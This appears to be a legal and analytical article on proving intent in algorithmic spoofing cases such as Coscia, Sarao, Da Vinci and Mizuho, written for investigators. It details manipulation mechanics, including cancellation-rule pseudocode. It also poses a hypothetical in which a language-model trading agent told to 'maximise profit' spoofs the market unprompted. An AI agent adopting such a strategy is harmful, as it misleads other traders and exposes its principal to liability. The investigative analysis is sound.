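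Under the majority's approach, the relevant period continues after the programmer finishes the code, until the contract forms, and includes the knowledge of anyone running the program. Otherwise a person could discover that a program was profiting from other people's errors, leave it on for that reason, and escape liability because the discovery came after the code was written. The same reasoning would suit a spoofing case in which a trader bought a program innocently and later found out how it made money.

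Boonen passed the test. The trial judge had accepted that he chose the fallback mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought trades at that price unlikely and had not considered in any detail how they might come about. He learned of Quoine's fault only after the trades were done. B2C2 therefore won on the contract. The majority had already decided that the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract, so its ruling on knowledge was a second reason for the same result.

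Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought it artificial to ask what Boonen foresaw months earlier. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened, and he considered it obvious that such a trader would have seen a malfunction. Boonen himself emailed Quoine the next morning under the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, and he saw no reason for their owners to be bound by an evident malfunction.

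Mance's test is a fair way to decide who should keep a windfall, but it would be poor for proving spoofing because it replaces the defendant's intent with what somebody else would have recognised afterwards. The majority's approach is more useful to a prosecutor because it focuses on a real person's purpose, although a Singapore contract ruling does not bind a criminal court in London or Chicago.

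How far that approach applies to a learned agent depends on why the majority looked to the programmer. The judges stressed that B2C2's software was deterministic, which they defined as always producing the same output from the same input. They added that it did exactly what its programmer had told it to do and could not develop its own responses. A program can have one of these properties without the other. A trained neural network with fixed parameters can give identical outputs for identical inputs, even though nobody chose those outputs. A spoofer could also write a program that picks the size of each large order at random. That program would not be deterministic under the court's definition, but its author's purpose would be as clear as Coscia's.

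The majority's reasoning depends on the second property because it traces an output back to the person who decided on it, and with a learned agent there may be no such person. The trial judge in *Quoine* had expected the law to develop for artificial intelligence, which he described as machines that could be said to have "a mind of their own". The appeal court did not address that problem. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on the ruling, discusses whose mental state should count in such a case.

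### Da Vinci and the company behind the account

The regulator may be able to hold a company responsible for trades made in an account it owns without finding out what its directors knew. The leading UK example is the High Court's decision in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Da Vinci Invest Ltd* (2015).

Szabolcs Banya, Gyorgy Szabolcs Brad and Tamas Pornye traded from Hungary. An earlier firm had suspended all three in 2007 after complaints about suspected layering. In 2010 they found a new backer in Da Vinci Invest, an English company with an office in Switzerland. Da Vinci put up £300,000 as security, and Goldman Sachs allowed the traders a daily limit of ten times that amount. Da Vinci and the traders agreed to share the profits equally.

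The traders used contracts for differences, which pay out the change in a share's price, instead of dealing in shares directly. Whenever they entered an order for a contract, Goldman Sachs's system covered the risk by placing an identical order for real shares in the bank's own name. The traders could therefore use contract orders to mislead the share market, and other traders could not see who was behind the resulting share orders.

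To push a price down, the traders entered large sell orders just above the best offer, followed by small ones, typically for 100 shares, that lowered the best offer slightly. They then entered more large sell orders near the new price. Once other sellers had lowered their prices too, the traders bought from them, cancelled their own sell orders and did the same in reverse. On 6 December 2010 they went through this cycle six times in 38 minutes in the shares of Aquarius Platinum, and the price rose and fell with their orders in a sawtooth pattern. At times they were paying more for the shares on one trading platform than they were asking on another, which Mr Justice Snowden thought made no legitimate economic sense.

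The regulator found 1,862 episodes of at least 75 orders each and examined 27 of them closely. In their large orders, the traders cancelled about eight shares for every one they traded, while in their small orders they traded three shares for every one they cancelled. They said that a single algorithm had generated their trading signals throughout, but they destroyed the algorithm when the regulator intervened in 2011. Snowden held the destruction against them, though the order records alone were enough to convince him. According to the FCA, the abuse affected 186 different shares, and the penalties totalled £7.57 million.

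Da Vinci argued that it was not responsible for the trading, because nobody who could be called its "directing mind and will" had ordered it or known what it was. Snowden rejected this because the civil test was objective and he had to decide only whether the traders had acted on the company's behalf. They had used accounts in its name and relied on its credit, and as far as Goldman Sachs was concerned the profits and losses were Da Vinci's. It made no difference that the traders were joint venture partners rather than employees.

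Snowden also gave a policy reason. If a company were liable only for trading that its directors knew about, directors would do best to give "as little attention as possible" to their traders or automated systems. He expressly included computer programs that employees had designed or operated. The remark was not essential to his decision, since humans had run this scheme, but it is the clearest judicial statement in these cases that a firm is responsible for what its software does.

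The company's state of mind did matter to the penalty, because the law at the time excused a defendant who reasonably believed the conduct was lawful or who had taken all reasonable precautions. Both sides agreed to judge Da Vinci by the state of mind of its managing director, Hendrick Klein. Klein had made no checks on the three men because, he said, checks would have "cost a lot of money". His risk manager could watch the accounts but looked only at profit and loss.

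The FCA alleged that Klein had deliberately looked away. Snowden was not persuaded, partly because Klein had forwarded to Goldman Sachs an email in which Brad came close to describing layering, and had offered the bank the trading records. But Snowden still called the company's approach "irresponsible and reckless". The company was therefore reckless in financing orders that the traders had placed as deliberate abuse.

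### The broker

Da Vinci also said it had relied on Goldman Sachs to catch any abuse. Snowden answered that the contract made Da Vinci responsible for everyone who used its access, and that the bank's systems could detect suspicious patterns only after the event.

Although the share orders went in under Goldman Sachs's name, neither it nor SunGard, the broker that replaced it, was a defendant. A broker that passes on orders automatically has no purpose of its own in placing them, but it can learn that a client's trading is manipulative. Goldman Sachs's surveillance found 12 suspicious episodes, and the bank reported Da Vinci to the regulator on 21 December 2010 and cut off its access the next day. If a broker reached the same conclusion but kept the account open for the commission, a prosecutor could treat it as an accomplice. Otherwise, the usual case against a broker is that its controls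 were poor, which does not depend on anyone's intent to mislead.

### When a company commits the crime

Snowden did not have to decide whose intention counted as the company's, but a court in a criminal case does, and the answer differs between the United States and the UK.

The US rule is broader. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a company has been criminally liable for what its employees and agents, however junior, do within the scope of their work, if they act at least partly for its benefit. The Commodity Exchange Act similarly treats what anyone working for a company does within the scope of their job as the company's act too. One junior trader's intent to cancel can therefore make a bank guilty of spoofing. JPMorgan, where Smith and Nowak worked, agreed in 2020 to pay about $920 million over spoofing by its traders.

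English law traditionally attributed a guilty mind to a company only if someone who embodied the company had one. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that the manager of one shop did not embody the company. That rule made it almost impossible to convict a large bank, because its directors do not monitor individual trading orders.

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 changed this for a list of financial offences, including the section 90 offence of creating a misleading impression. Since December 2023, a company has been guilty of one of these offences if a senior manager commits it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant part in running the whole business or a substantial part of it. The head of a large trading division would probably qualify, but a junior trader would not.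 A government bill introduced in February 2025 extends the rule to all crimes, which makes little difference to spoofing.

The 2023 Act also created an offence of failing to prevent fraud, in force since September 2025. A large organisation commits it if an employee, agent or other associate commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. The associate's seniority does not matter, so the offence is closer to the US rule. However, its list of frauds leaves out section 90, so a prosecutor would have to show that the spoofing was also fraud under the Fraud Act 2006, a possibility that Cornerstone Research's *The Legal and Economic Implications from Recent UK Spoofing Cases* mentions. When that article appeared, UK regulators had not criminally prosecuted anyone for spoofing.

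All these rules attribute a human being's crime to a company. If a learned agent produced the orders and no employee meant them to mislead anyone, there is no crime to attribute. Some US courts have treated a company as knowing everything its employees knew between them. That might help prosecutors if one employee knew that an agent cancelled nearly all its large orders and another knew that those orders moved the price, but their combined knowledge would still not be an intention to cancel.

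### The customer who delegates to an agent

Until recently, the person behind a trading program was nearly always a professional. Chmiel (2026), in *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived*, reports a count of at least ten brokers and platform vendors that connected AI agents to live client accounts in the first half of 2026. eToro lets customers hand a fixed budget to an agent of their own. Moomoo offers a tool that turns plain English into orders, and ThinkMarkets supplies its own agent, ChelseaAI. Robinhood alone had reported more than 150,000 agent-run accounts by September, according to Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*

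No regulator had written rules specifically for these accounts when Chmiel's article appeared in July. The FCA's Mills Review, published the same day, acknowledged that accountability becomes harder to trace as systems act on their own, but supported relying on existing rules.

Suppose a customer connects an agent built on a language model to her futures account, tells it to "maximise profit" and goes to work. During the day the agent repeatedly enters a large sell order just above the best offer, buys a few contracts as the price slips, and cancels the large order, though nobody told it to trade this way.

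Like Coscia, the customer set a trading program going and keeps the profit, but she gave it only a goal, whereas he specified the method. She did not intend to cancel any orders, because she did not know there were any, so a US charge of spoofing or fraud should fail. If she had told the program to show large orders and cancel them before they traded, that instruction would be good evidence of the necessary intent.

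In the UK, the FCA could begin by arguing from *Da Vinci* that the orders were the customer's, because they were placed from her account, on her credit and for her benefit. If the test is as objective as Snowden said, she may have committed market abuse without knowing it. But in Mr Justice Baker's later example of the two sellers, it matters whether the seller meant to sell, and this customer had no intention either way. The FCA could say that the order signalled a willing seller when there was none. She could reply that she had authorised the agent to trade and would have had to honour any sale. None of the judgments discussed here settles the point. Snowden's policy argument favours the FCA, since otherwise customers too would benefit from paying no attention.

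The developer who built the agent is further from the wrongdoing than Thakkar was, because the software has no function designed to keep orders from trading and the developer knows nothing about this customer. Under the *Quoine* test, the developer neither foresaw the scheme nor set out to profit from it. That would change if the developer had seen the agent spoof in tests and released it anyway. In the US, the CFTC could then allege recklessness under Rule 180.1. The company that trained the underlying language model is even further removed, unless it too had seen such results.

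The broker's liability depends largely on whether it only connected the customer's agent or supplied one itself. If it only connected the agent, it resembles Goldman Sachs, which had to watch for abuse but had no part in designing it. If it supplied the agent, it is also the developer, and it can compare the orders of thousands of accounts running the same agent and might notice a pattern that no single customer could. If a senior manager saw that pattern and kept the agent on sale because it was profitable, a court would then have a human decision to examine and, in either country, possibly a way to hold the company liable.

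The customer's position can also change. Suppose that after a week she reads the order log, sees 200 large sell orders, all cancelled, alongside a series of profitable small purchases, and leaves the agent on. On the majority's reasoning in *Quoine*, her new knowledge counts, and the agent places each later order under a plan she has knowingly adopted. The prosecution would still have to prove that she read and understood the log. Many customers will look only at the profit, as Da Vinci's risk manager did.

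## Evidence from code, specifications and messages

A trader who spoofs with a rule-based program has to set out the plan in advance, in enough detail for a computer to follow, and often has to explain it to a programmer, whereas someone who spoofs by hand can keep the plan in their head. Investigators can then look for the trader's specifications, the resulting code and the messages between the trader and the programmer.

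The specification comes closest to showing the trader's purpose because it describes the program the trader wanted, whether or not the programmer managed to build it. If nobody wrote one down, investigators have to rely on the programmer, who may misremember or want to avoid blame. Source code is harder to dispute because it determines what the program will do, even in situations that never came up in trading. But a rule can have more than one use, and code seldom records why somebody chose it. The trader may also never have switched on the suspicious function. Investigators therefore also need the order sizes, distances and time limits the trader entered, and the log of when each function was running.

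Change requests can reveal more than the original specification, because a trader who wants a fix has to say what went wrong. Traders may also state their purpose outright in other messages, though they may be joking or boasting.

### The programs Coscia commissioned

Michael Coscia had 25 years' experience and owned Panther Energy Trading, a trading company in New Jersey. He commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, from the programmer Jeremiah Park. According to Ripple, Park testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy" and that the large orders were there to "pump" the market. Park took this to mean that Coscia wanted other firms' algorithms to react. By the trial in 2015 the request was at least four years old, but the programs' rules matched Park's account, so the jury did not have to rely on his memory alone.

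The FCA's *Final Notice* (2013) describes how a sequence began. The program waited until the best bid and offer had stayed the same for a minimum time, the spread was wide enough, and the number of lots at the touch was within set limits. It then entered a small order, typically for 10 to 20 lots, at or near the touch, followed by several orders of more than 50 lots on the other side, each at a better price than the last. In pseudocode, the rules for cancelling them were roughly these:

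```
while any large order is in the book:

    if about 300 milliseconds have passed:
        cancel every remaining order, large or small

    if any large order has partly filled:
        cancel the rest of it and all other large orders

    if the small order has filled completely:
        cancel all large orders
```

The FCA gives an example from Brent crude oil futures, in which the best bid was 115.86 and the best offer 115.88 when the program started.

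| Milliseconds | What the program did |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Bid for 17 lots at 115.86 |
| 23 to 231 | Offered 122 lots at 115.89, 85 at 115.88 and 54 at 115.87 |
| 232 to 234 | Bought the 17 lots at 115.86 |
| 257 to 265 | Cancelled all three large offers |
| 294 | Offered 17 lots at 115.88 |
| 316 to 550 | Bid for 99 lots at 115.82, 88 at 115.83 and 122 at 115.86 |
| 579 | Sold the 17 lots at 115.88 |
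| 593 to 609 | Cancelled all three large bids |

Coscia made $340 in about six-tenths of a second. After buying 17 lots, his program tried to sell 17 lots at 115.88. Only 33 milliseconds earlier, it had cancelled an order to sell 85 lots at the same price. A trader who had wanted that order to fill would have had little reason to cancel it just when there was something to sell.

### Why the three rules point to an intent to cancel

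Each rule has a possible innocent use. A time limit protects a trader from leaving an outdated price in a fast market, and Coscia's applied to both large and small orders. A trader may withdraw after a partial fill because the counterparty might know something the trader doesn't. If two orders are alternatives, it makes sense to cancel one when the other fills.

The partial-fill rule is harder to explain because a partial fill of a large order cancelled all the large orders, while a partial fill of the small order cancelled nothing. When CFTC lawyers asked Coscia about this difference in a deposition, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he said that there was "less risk there" and that he had thought it common sense. An order for 17 lots does carry less risk than one for 122, but Coscia had chosen to offer 122 and could have offered fewer if he found that too risky.

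Ripple distinguishes spoofing from lawful conditional orders, such as a stop-loss that trades if the price falls, by whether the owner means the order to trade in some circumstances. Coscia's large orders also looked conditional on paper, because his rules took the form "cancel if something happens", but read together the rules left almost no circumstance in which those orders would trade. The program cancelled them if nobody traded within the time limit or if someone filled the small order. If someone began to fill a large order, the program withdrew the rest. A trader could fill one completely only by taking all of it before the program could react. Ripple concluded that Coscia had a present intent "to always cancel the large orders".

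An investigator can apply the same reasoning to any rule-based program by listing what could happen to an order after it enters the book and checking in which cases the program would leave it there to trade. If there are none, the number of conditions the programmer attached doesn't matter.

### The trading record and Coscia's defence

The exchanges' records confirmed that the programs worked as Park had described. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders filled, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed in the order book for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders. His order-to-trade ratio, the average size of his orders divided by the average size of his trades, was 1,592%, while other traders' ratios ranged from 91% to 264%.

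In the FCA's figures for Brent futures, about 3.5% of Coscia's large orders traded at least in part, but only 0.1% filled completely. His program therefore cancelled about 97% of the large orders that had started to fill, compared with 29% of the small ones. These cancellation rates cover only orders that someone wanted to trade with, whereas a low fill rate alone could mean that nobody wanted to trade at Coscia's price.

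John Redman, a compliance director at Intercontinental Exchange, where Coscia also traded, testified that most people place orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate. Coscia was the only trader Redman's team had examined who used two sizes with completely different cancellation rates.

Coscia's defence was that he had placed real orders. Other traders could accept them, and did in thousands of transactions. He also gave the CFTC a commercial explanation. Over years of watching the screen, he had noticed that more trading took place when one side of the market was larger than the other, so he had a program made to produce lopsided markets. He thereby conceded that the large orders were there to affect other people's trading, but not that he intended to cancel them, since someone might place a large order to attract business and still be content to have it filled. The prosecution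 needed the cancellation rules to rule out that possibility.

Ripple answered the claim that the orders were real by adopting the government's reply that Coscia "confuses illusory orders with an illusion of market movement". An order that anyone can trade against can still mislead other traders about what its owner wants. The jury convicted Coscia on every count after a seven-day trial. Ripple upheld the verdict, noting that no single piece of circumstantial evidence necessarily establishes spoofing, but that a rational jury could easily have found intent from all of it together.

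Three traders at other firms described their losses, which ranged from $480 in 400 milliseconds to one trader's estimate of probably the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Nobody could calculate the total loss across thousands of anonymous trades, so the trial judge used Coscia's $1.4 million gain instead when he set the prison sentence of three years, to be followed by two years of supervised release.

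### What the regulators made of the same code

Both regulators had settled with Coscia in July 2013, more than a year before his indictment. The CFTC's *In the Matter of Panther Energy Trading LLC and Michael J. Coscia* infers intent almost entirely from design. It says he used an algorithm "designed to cancel orders prior to execution", gives one example of its trading in crude oil, and quotes no messages. Coscia neither admitted nor denied the findings, so nobody tested whether this evidence would have been enough in a contested case.

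The FCA did not have to prove intent to manipulate, but it found that Coscia had acted deliberately because he had designed the algorithms and set out to profit from them. That finding affected the penalty. The FCA rated the abuse at level four on a five-level scale of seriousness and set the total at his profit plus three times that amount. It then reduced the total to $903,176 because he had settled early. It did not help Coscia that he had lost $9,350 on one of the three products, gas oil, or that the FCA said the scheme had no significant impact on prices.

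The CFTC also banned Coscia from trading for a year, and according to the law firm Cadwalader, CME imposed a six-month ban. The $1.4 million in profits he had to surrender to the CFTC largely overlapped with the $1.3 million he had to surrender to CME, because the CFTC deducted whatever he paid the exchange.

### Sarao's requests and messages

Coscia's prosecutors relied on finished programs and a programmer's testimony. Prosecutors of Navinder Sarao, whose software led to Thakkar's trial, had the emails in which he asked for the functions he wanted. Sarao traded S&P 500 futures, known as E-minis, from a bedroom in his parents' house in west London. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2015), he worked with four programmers, one after another, starting in January 2009.

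He told the first of them in January that a new function had to be workable "in terms of me moving the market like we discussed". A few days later he wrote that when he was short, meaning that he would profit from a fall in the price, he wanted to "spoof it" down. He asked for several protections for his large orders:

- "Cancel if close" would withdraw an order if the market price came within a chosen distance.
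- "Cancel on trade" would withdraw it if anyone traded at the order's price.
- Another rule would withdraw it if too few orders stood between it and the market.
- "Back of the book" would keep it last in the queue at its price.

These rules all reduce the risk that the large order will be filled. In the worked example at the start, 60 lots had to trade before a buyer could reach the spoofer's large order. Sarao's functions monitored that kind of buffer and removed the order as the buffer shrank. None of them required new information about the contract's value.

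His complaints during testing are even stronger evidence. In February 2009 he told the programmer, "I'm getting hit on my spoofs all the time", meaning that others were trading with those orders, and said it was costing him a lot of money. In May he was still complaining. He also reported that "cancel on trade" was too sensitive, because it fired when a single lot traded, and he wanted to set the threshold himself. A higher threshold would have left his order on display for longer, and being at the back of the queue would still have given him some warning before his own lots traded.

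The fills do support Sarao's later claim that other traders could trade against his orders. But he reported those fills to his programmer as faults. He also asked for an easy way to vary his order sizes, because if he kept using the same ones, people would notice and make his spoofing "pointless".

When exchanges and regulators questioned him, he gave a different account. In 2010 he told Eurex, a German exchange, that he used no program that reduced his orders' chance of being filled. In May 2014 he described himself to the FCA as an "old school point and click" trader whose orders were "100% at risk, 100% of the time". He admitted placing orders that followed the market up and down, but said he did so rarely and only to catch "blips" in the price.

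That could explain keeping orders a few steps from the touch, where a sudden jump might reach them at an attractive price, but a trader hoping for such a jump would not want to be at the back of the queue or complain about fills. As for "rarely", the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) records that he switched on this function, which prosecutors called dynamic layering, about 3,653 times. The function typically placed five sell orders at least two steps above the best offer and moved them within half a second whenever the best offer moved.

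The emails' age weakened them as evidence. They dated from 2009, before the spoofing ban existed, and prosecutors based their single count of spoofing on orders from 10 March 2014. Prosecutors therefore had to connect what Sarao wanted in 2009 with what he was doing five years later. They alleged that an automated program had placed more than 99% of the layered orders, and that Sarao had continued to have such functions developed after 2009. He also knew about the ban. When his broker sent him a summary of the CFTC's guidance in 2013, he replied "Lol" and said he could switch on his computer and see the same people breaking the rules every day.

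Sarao initially fought extradition. His expert witness, the finance professor Lawrence Harris, said that traders commonly customise their software, that 99% of all orders end in cancellation, and that Sarao's orders were "real orders not bogus". Purdy (2016), in *The Government of the United States of America v Navinder Singh Sarao*, set out this evidence alongside the emails but expressed no view on guilt, which was a matter for a trial. Harris's general points were sound, and a prosecutor with only customised software and a high cancellation rate as evidence would have had a weak case. But those points do not explain why Sarao would tell his programmer that he was being hit on his spoofs.

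Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, so there was no trial. He admitted that when he placed the orders, he intended to cancel them. The plea agreement explains how his program's "back of the book" function worked. Whenever another trader joined the queue behind Sarao's order, the program added one lot to the order, and the exchange then treated it as a new arrival and sent it to the back. It is hard to think of an honest reason for automatically giving up a place in the queue. The agreement also covers orders about which code could not have proved anything, because Sarao entered and cancelled them with his mouse. These include 802 orders of 2,000 lots each, the largest size the exchange allowed.

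Navinder Sarao admitted gaining at least $12.9 million from spoofing, less than a third of the roughly $40 million that prosecutors said he had made trading E-minis between 2010 and 2014. MLex's *Flash crash trader pleads guilty, agrees to $38 million fine* (2016) reports that the CFTC settlement also banned him permanently from trading.

The two counts carried a maximum of 30 years in prison. In January 2020 Judge Virginia Kendall sentenced Sarao to the four months he had already spent in a London jail and a year of home detention. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), prosecutors had asked for no further jail time because he had admitted his crimes and helped them with other cases, and because he had a diagnosis of Asperger's syndrome. The sentence is therefore a poor measure of how serious the judge thought the spoofing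 was, and she insisted on home detention because of the severity of the offense.

### Athena and orders that really trade

Cancellation rules do not help prove intent when a manipulator wants every order to fill. In October 2014 the SEC (2014) announced its first manipulation case against a high-frequency trading firm, New York-based Athena Capital Research. The SEC accused Athena not of spoofing but of "marking the close", or trading near the end of the day to influence the closing price.

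Nasdaq sets the closing price in an auction. If the auction has orders to buy more shares than are for sale, a firm can offer to supply the difference at the closing price. Athena did this, then bought the shares it needed in the ordinary market before the close. (When there were more shares for sale than buyers wanted, it did the reverse.) That is not wrong in itself, but an algorithm that Athena called Gravy made a large share of the purchases in the last two seconds of the day, which pushed up the price at which Athena was about to sell. Other algorithms, called Collars, helped Athena's auction orders get priority, and those orders were at least partly filled more than 98% of the time. Between June and December 2009, Athena's trades made up over 70% of Nasdaq volume in the affected shares in the final seconds of the day.

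An honest firm might also trade late, because it learns only near the close how many shares it will need. Athena's orders were real and it kept what it bought until the auction, so the order records were consistent with that explanation. Staff emails made it less plausible. One described the strategy as "owning the game". According to the magazine CFO, a manager commented on an occasion when the trading did not move the price. A firm that only needs the shares should be pleased to buy them without raising the price, so investigators would want to know whether staff treated such a day as a success or a failure.

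Athena paid a $1 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC had charged it under Rule 10b-5, which requires only recklessness, and no court decided how strong the emails were as evidence. An algorithm's nickname or a boast about a game would be weak evidence on its own, but these messages were about a program whose trades moved prices in the direction that made Athena money.

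### Three checks for an investigator

An investigator with access to a rule-based program should first find out whether its cancellation rules fire when a fill becomes likely. Reading the code may be enough, or someone can run the program on recorded market data. Rules of this kind differ from rules that respond to new information about value. A market maker's program cancels an offer because a related contract has risen, even if no buyer is near, whereas Sarao's cancelled because a buyer was near, even if nothing else had changed. The two conditions often coincide, since prices tend to approach an order when there is news, so investigators need to read each rule together with the others and with the trader's use of it. A learned agent has no written cancellation rule to read, so its investigators need other methods.

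| Cancellation rule | Possible honest reason | What would point to spoofing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After a fixed time | The price may be out of date | The time is long enough for other programs to react but too short for most large orders to fill |
| After a partial fill | The other side may be better informed | The rule applies only to the large orders |
| When an order on the other side fills | The trader wanted only one of the two trades | The program then enters a new, smaller order in the direction it has just cancelled |
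| When the market comes close | The trader wanted to catch only sudden jumps | The trader complains when the orders fill |
| When few orders remain in front | The trader takes a thinning book as a sign that the price will move | The program enters the order again as soon as others are there to protect it |

Investigators can also check whether anyone tested the program for fills and what they did with the results. A developer who wants large orders to trade will measure how often they do and treat a very low figure as a problem. Coscia ran his programs for ten weeks with almost none of his large orders filling, and stopped only after Intercontinental Exchange raised concerns. Sarao tested for fills and asked his programmer to prevent them. A lack of test results may only mean that the firm was careless.

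Finally, the investigator should establish whether the documents predate the investigation. A specification written before the first trade is much better evidence than an explanation composed for a regulator, whether it helps or hurts the firm. This helps honest firms most, because an old design note that gives a commercial reason for a cancellation rule is hard to dismiss as an excuse. Sarao's first emails about spoofing date from January and February 2009, and the Chicago exchange did not contact him about his orders until March. He claimed to trade by hand only after somebody had asked. The investigator should also date the code, since a program may go through many versions and only the one running on the day placed the orders. Later messages can still show that someone carried on after a warning, as Sarao's reply about the CFTC's guidance helped to do.

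## Inferring purpose from orders and cancellations

In the Coscia and Sarao cases, investigators had code, emails or a programmer's testimony to explain the orders. Without such evidence, they have to infer a trader's purpose from the order flow, the time-stamped record of orders placed, changed, cancelled and filled. The fullest UK test of this method is the Mizuho case, in which the Upper Tribunal (2025) found that Diego Urra, Poojan Sheth and Jorge Lopez Gonzalez had committed market abuse in Italian government bond futures. All three traded by hand, but an exchange records the same messages whether a person or a program sends them, so investigators can analyse a program's orders the same way.

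The FCA had reviewed at least some of the traders' phone calls, emails and chats, but had no message in which any of them described a plan to mislead the market. Two colleagues on the same desk had noticed nothing suspicious. The traders accepted that the order records were accurate but disputed the inference that they had never wanted their large orders to trade.

### The orders at Mizuho

Mizuho's desk quoted prices to clients who wanted to buy or sell government bonds. After buying bonds from a client, the desk would lose money if their price fell, so a trader usually sold futures to offset the risk. One lot of futures offset roughly €100,000 of ten-year bonds. Futures prices moved in one-cent steps, called ticks, each worth €10 a lot. Most of the desk's futures orders were small, many of them hedges of this kind.

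The traders also entered orders for 200 to 500 lots and cancelled almost all of them. In July 2016 Eurex, where the futures trade, asked about two episodes on 29 June. Mizuho's compliance department investigated and called its conclusion "indeterminate". The FCA later obtained about 16.5 million lines of order data and identified 233 instances, containing 341 large orders, in which it said the traders had used large orders to get small ones filled.

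### The features the FCA relied on

The FCA counted an order as large if it showed at least 200 lots. Only 0.02% of orders in this market over the two months were that big. A more useful measure compares an order with the rest of the book at the moment it arrives. When Sheth entered one order for 400 lots, no price level in the book showed as many as 100 lots. An investigator should also add together large orders that are in the book at the same time, because other traders react to the total. Sheth once had four orders for 500 lots on the same side.

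The traders displayed their large orders in full but entered some of the small ones as icebergs. Lopez once showed only three lots of a five-lot sell order but all 200 lots of the bid he placed against it. Someone who really wants to buy 200 lots has more reason to hide their size than someone selling five. The traders replied that an iceberg order can trade slowly because each new slice joins the back of the queue. They said they had wanted somebody to take the whole order at once. The tribunal accepted that this could be a reason not to use an iceberg.

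Distance from the touch is the number of ticks between an order and the best price on its own side. The large orders were generally two to four ticks away, where other traders could see them but the orders in front would be filled first. The traders said they chose those prices because they wanted a bargain.

The FCA also alleged that every large order was in the book at the same time as a small order on the other side, though the tribunal found at least one that was not. On average, the traders cancelled the last large order about five seconds after most of the small order had filled. By then, 95% of the small orders' volume had traded. A short delay is suspicious because a trader who wants the large order to trade has no obvious reason to withdraw it when a separate, smaller order fills. The traders answered that one market movement could cause both the fill and the cancellation. If the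 price rises, a small sell order may fill, and a large bid below the market becomes less likely to trade.

Order sizes also repeated. Urra placed 36 large orders in the instances where he acted alone, and 30 of them were for 444, 450, 490 or 400 lots. The risk left on a dealer's book varies from trade to trade, so the sizes of genuine hedges should vary too. The traders said the large orders were not hedges for trades the desk had already done. If that is true, this argument is much weaker.

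Finally, the traders did not net their orders. As the FCA put it, someone who wants to buy ten lots and sell 500 can simply offer 490, which costs less than trading on both sides. The traders said that the small order covered a risk the desk already had, while the large one was an attempt to trade at a better price. That explanation is reasonable if the large order was genuine, so the failure to net is weak evidence of manipulation on its own.

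### One instance, message by message

An appendix to the decision describes an instance from the afternoon of 7 June 2016. Mizuho was buying €10 million of bonds from a client, and Urra was selling 40 lots of futures to hedge part of the purchase.

| Timing | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 15:31:06.983 | Urra offers 40 lots, showing nine at a time |
| Within the next half-second | 18 lots trade |
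| For more than ten seconds after that | Nothing trades |
| Then | Urra bids for 444 lots, all visible |
| Within 0.2 seconds of the bid | The small sale starts trading again |
| 0.56 seconds after the bid | The last of the 40 lots trades |
| 1.90 seconds after the bid | Urra cancels the whole bid |

The bid was 11 times the size of the sale and 49 times the part of the sale that other traders could see. Urra cancelled it 1.34 seconds after the sale was complete. When he entered the bid, he had 22 lots left to sell, so if he had wanted both orders to trade, he could have placed a single bid for 422 lots instead.

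Urra said his best guess was that he had concluded the bid would not trade. The FCA answered that two seconds was too short to reach that conclusion. In his favour, the sale had begun to fill before he entered the bid, as the small order had in 22% of the instances, and there were plenty of other orders in the book. The remaining 22 lots might therefore have sold without the bid.

On 15 June, Lopez offered five lots at 140.62, and none sold in the next 12.4 seconds. He then bid for 200 lots at 140.59. Three of the five lots sold 0.15 seconds after the bid, and the other two had sold by 0.35 seconds. He cancelled the bid 2.9 seconds later. The same sequence appears in other instances.

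| Trader | How long the small order had gone without trading | How soon it traded after the large order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urra | More than 10 seconds | Within 0.2 seconds |
| Urra | More than 9 seconds | Within 0.3 seconds |
| Urra | More than 7 seconds | Within 0.1 seconds |
| Lopez | More than 12 seconds | Within 0.2 seconds |
| Lopez | More than 28 seconds | Within 0.7 seconds |

The large orders did not always have this effect. One of Sheth's stood for nine seconds without getting his small order filled, and the small order filled only after he improved its price and entered two more large orders. To judge how unusual the quick fills were, an investigator could look at how suddenly small orders started trading when no large order was opposite them. The traders placed 1,375 such small orders in the same two months.

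The Upper Tribunal said it could not know whether the large orders had moved the market, but the FCA did not have to prove that they had. The traders' expert argued that the market was busy enough to absorb the orders without anyone reacting. However, he had counted trading over whole minutes, and many of the orders lasted only seconds. For one order that was in the book for 2.51 seconds, he counted 204 lots of other trading, of which 194 traded before the order arrived or after it had gone. The exchange's data included exact times, so he did not need to round them.

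### Comparing the traders with the rest of the market

The FCA also compared the Mizuho traders' large orders with other firms'. It alleged that the traders had cancelled 98.5% of their large orders before any part traded, compared with 27.72% for other firms, and had placed only 1.93% at the best price, compared with 80.34%. The tribunal examined a summary of the exchange's data and made findings to the same effect.

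| Measure | Mizuho | Other firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large orders cancelled before any part traded | 98.5% | 27.72% |
| Share of the lots in large orders that traded | 0.44% | 20.7% |
| Share of the lots in small orders that traded | 66.98% | 16.58% |
| Large orders at the best price or better | 1.93% | 80.34% |

The first row is measured by number of orders and the second by volume, so an order for 500 lots that sells one lot before its owner cancels it counts as traded in the first row but adds almost nothing to the second. An investigator should calculate both, because a spoofer whose orders other traders occasionally hit will look more normal by number than by volume. In the third row, Mizuho's traders were much better than other firms at getting small orders filled, which rules out the possibility that they were simply bad at getting orders filled.

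But the other firms vary widely around these averages. Flow Traders, which specialises in high-frequency trading, entered 352 large orders, and none of them traded. Those orders make up more than half of the untouched large orders from firms other than Mizuho. Without them, those firms' cancellation rate falls from 27.72% to about 15%, which makes Mizuho look even more unusual, but Flow Traders' own rate was 100%, higher than Mizuho's.

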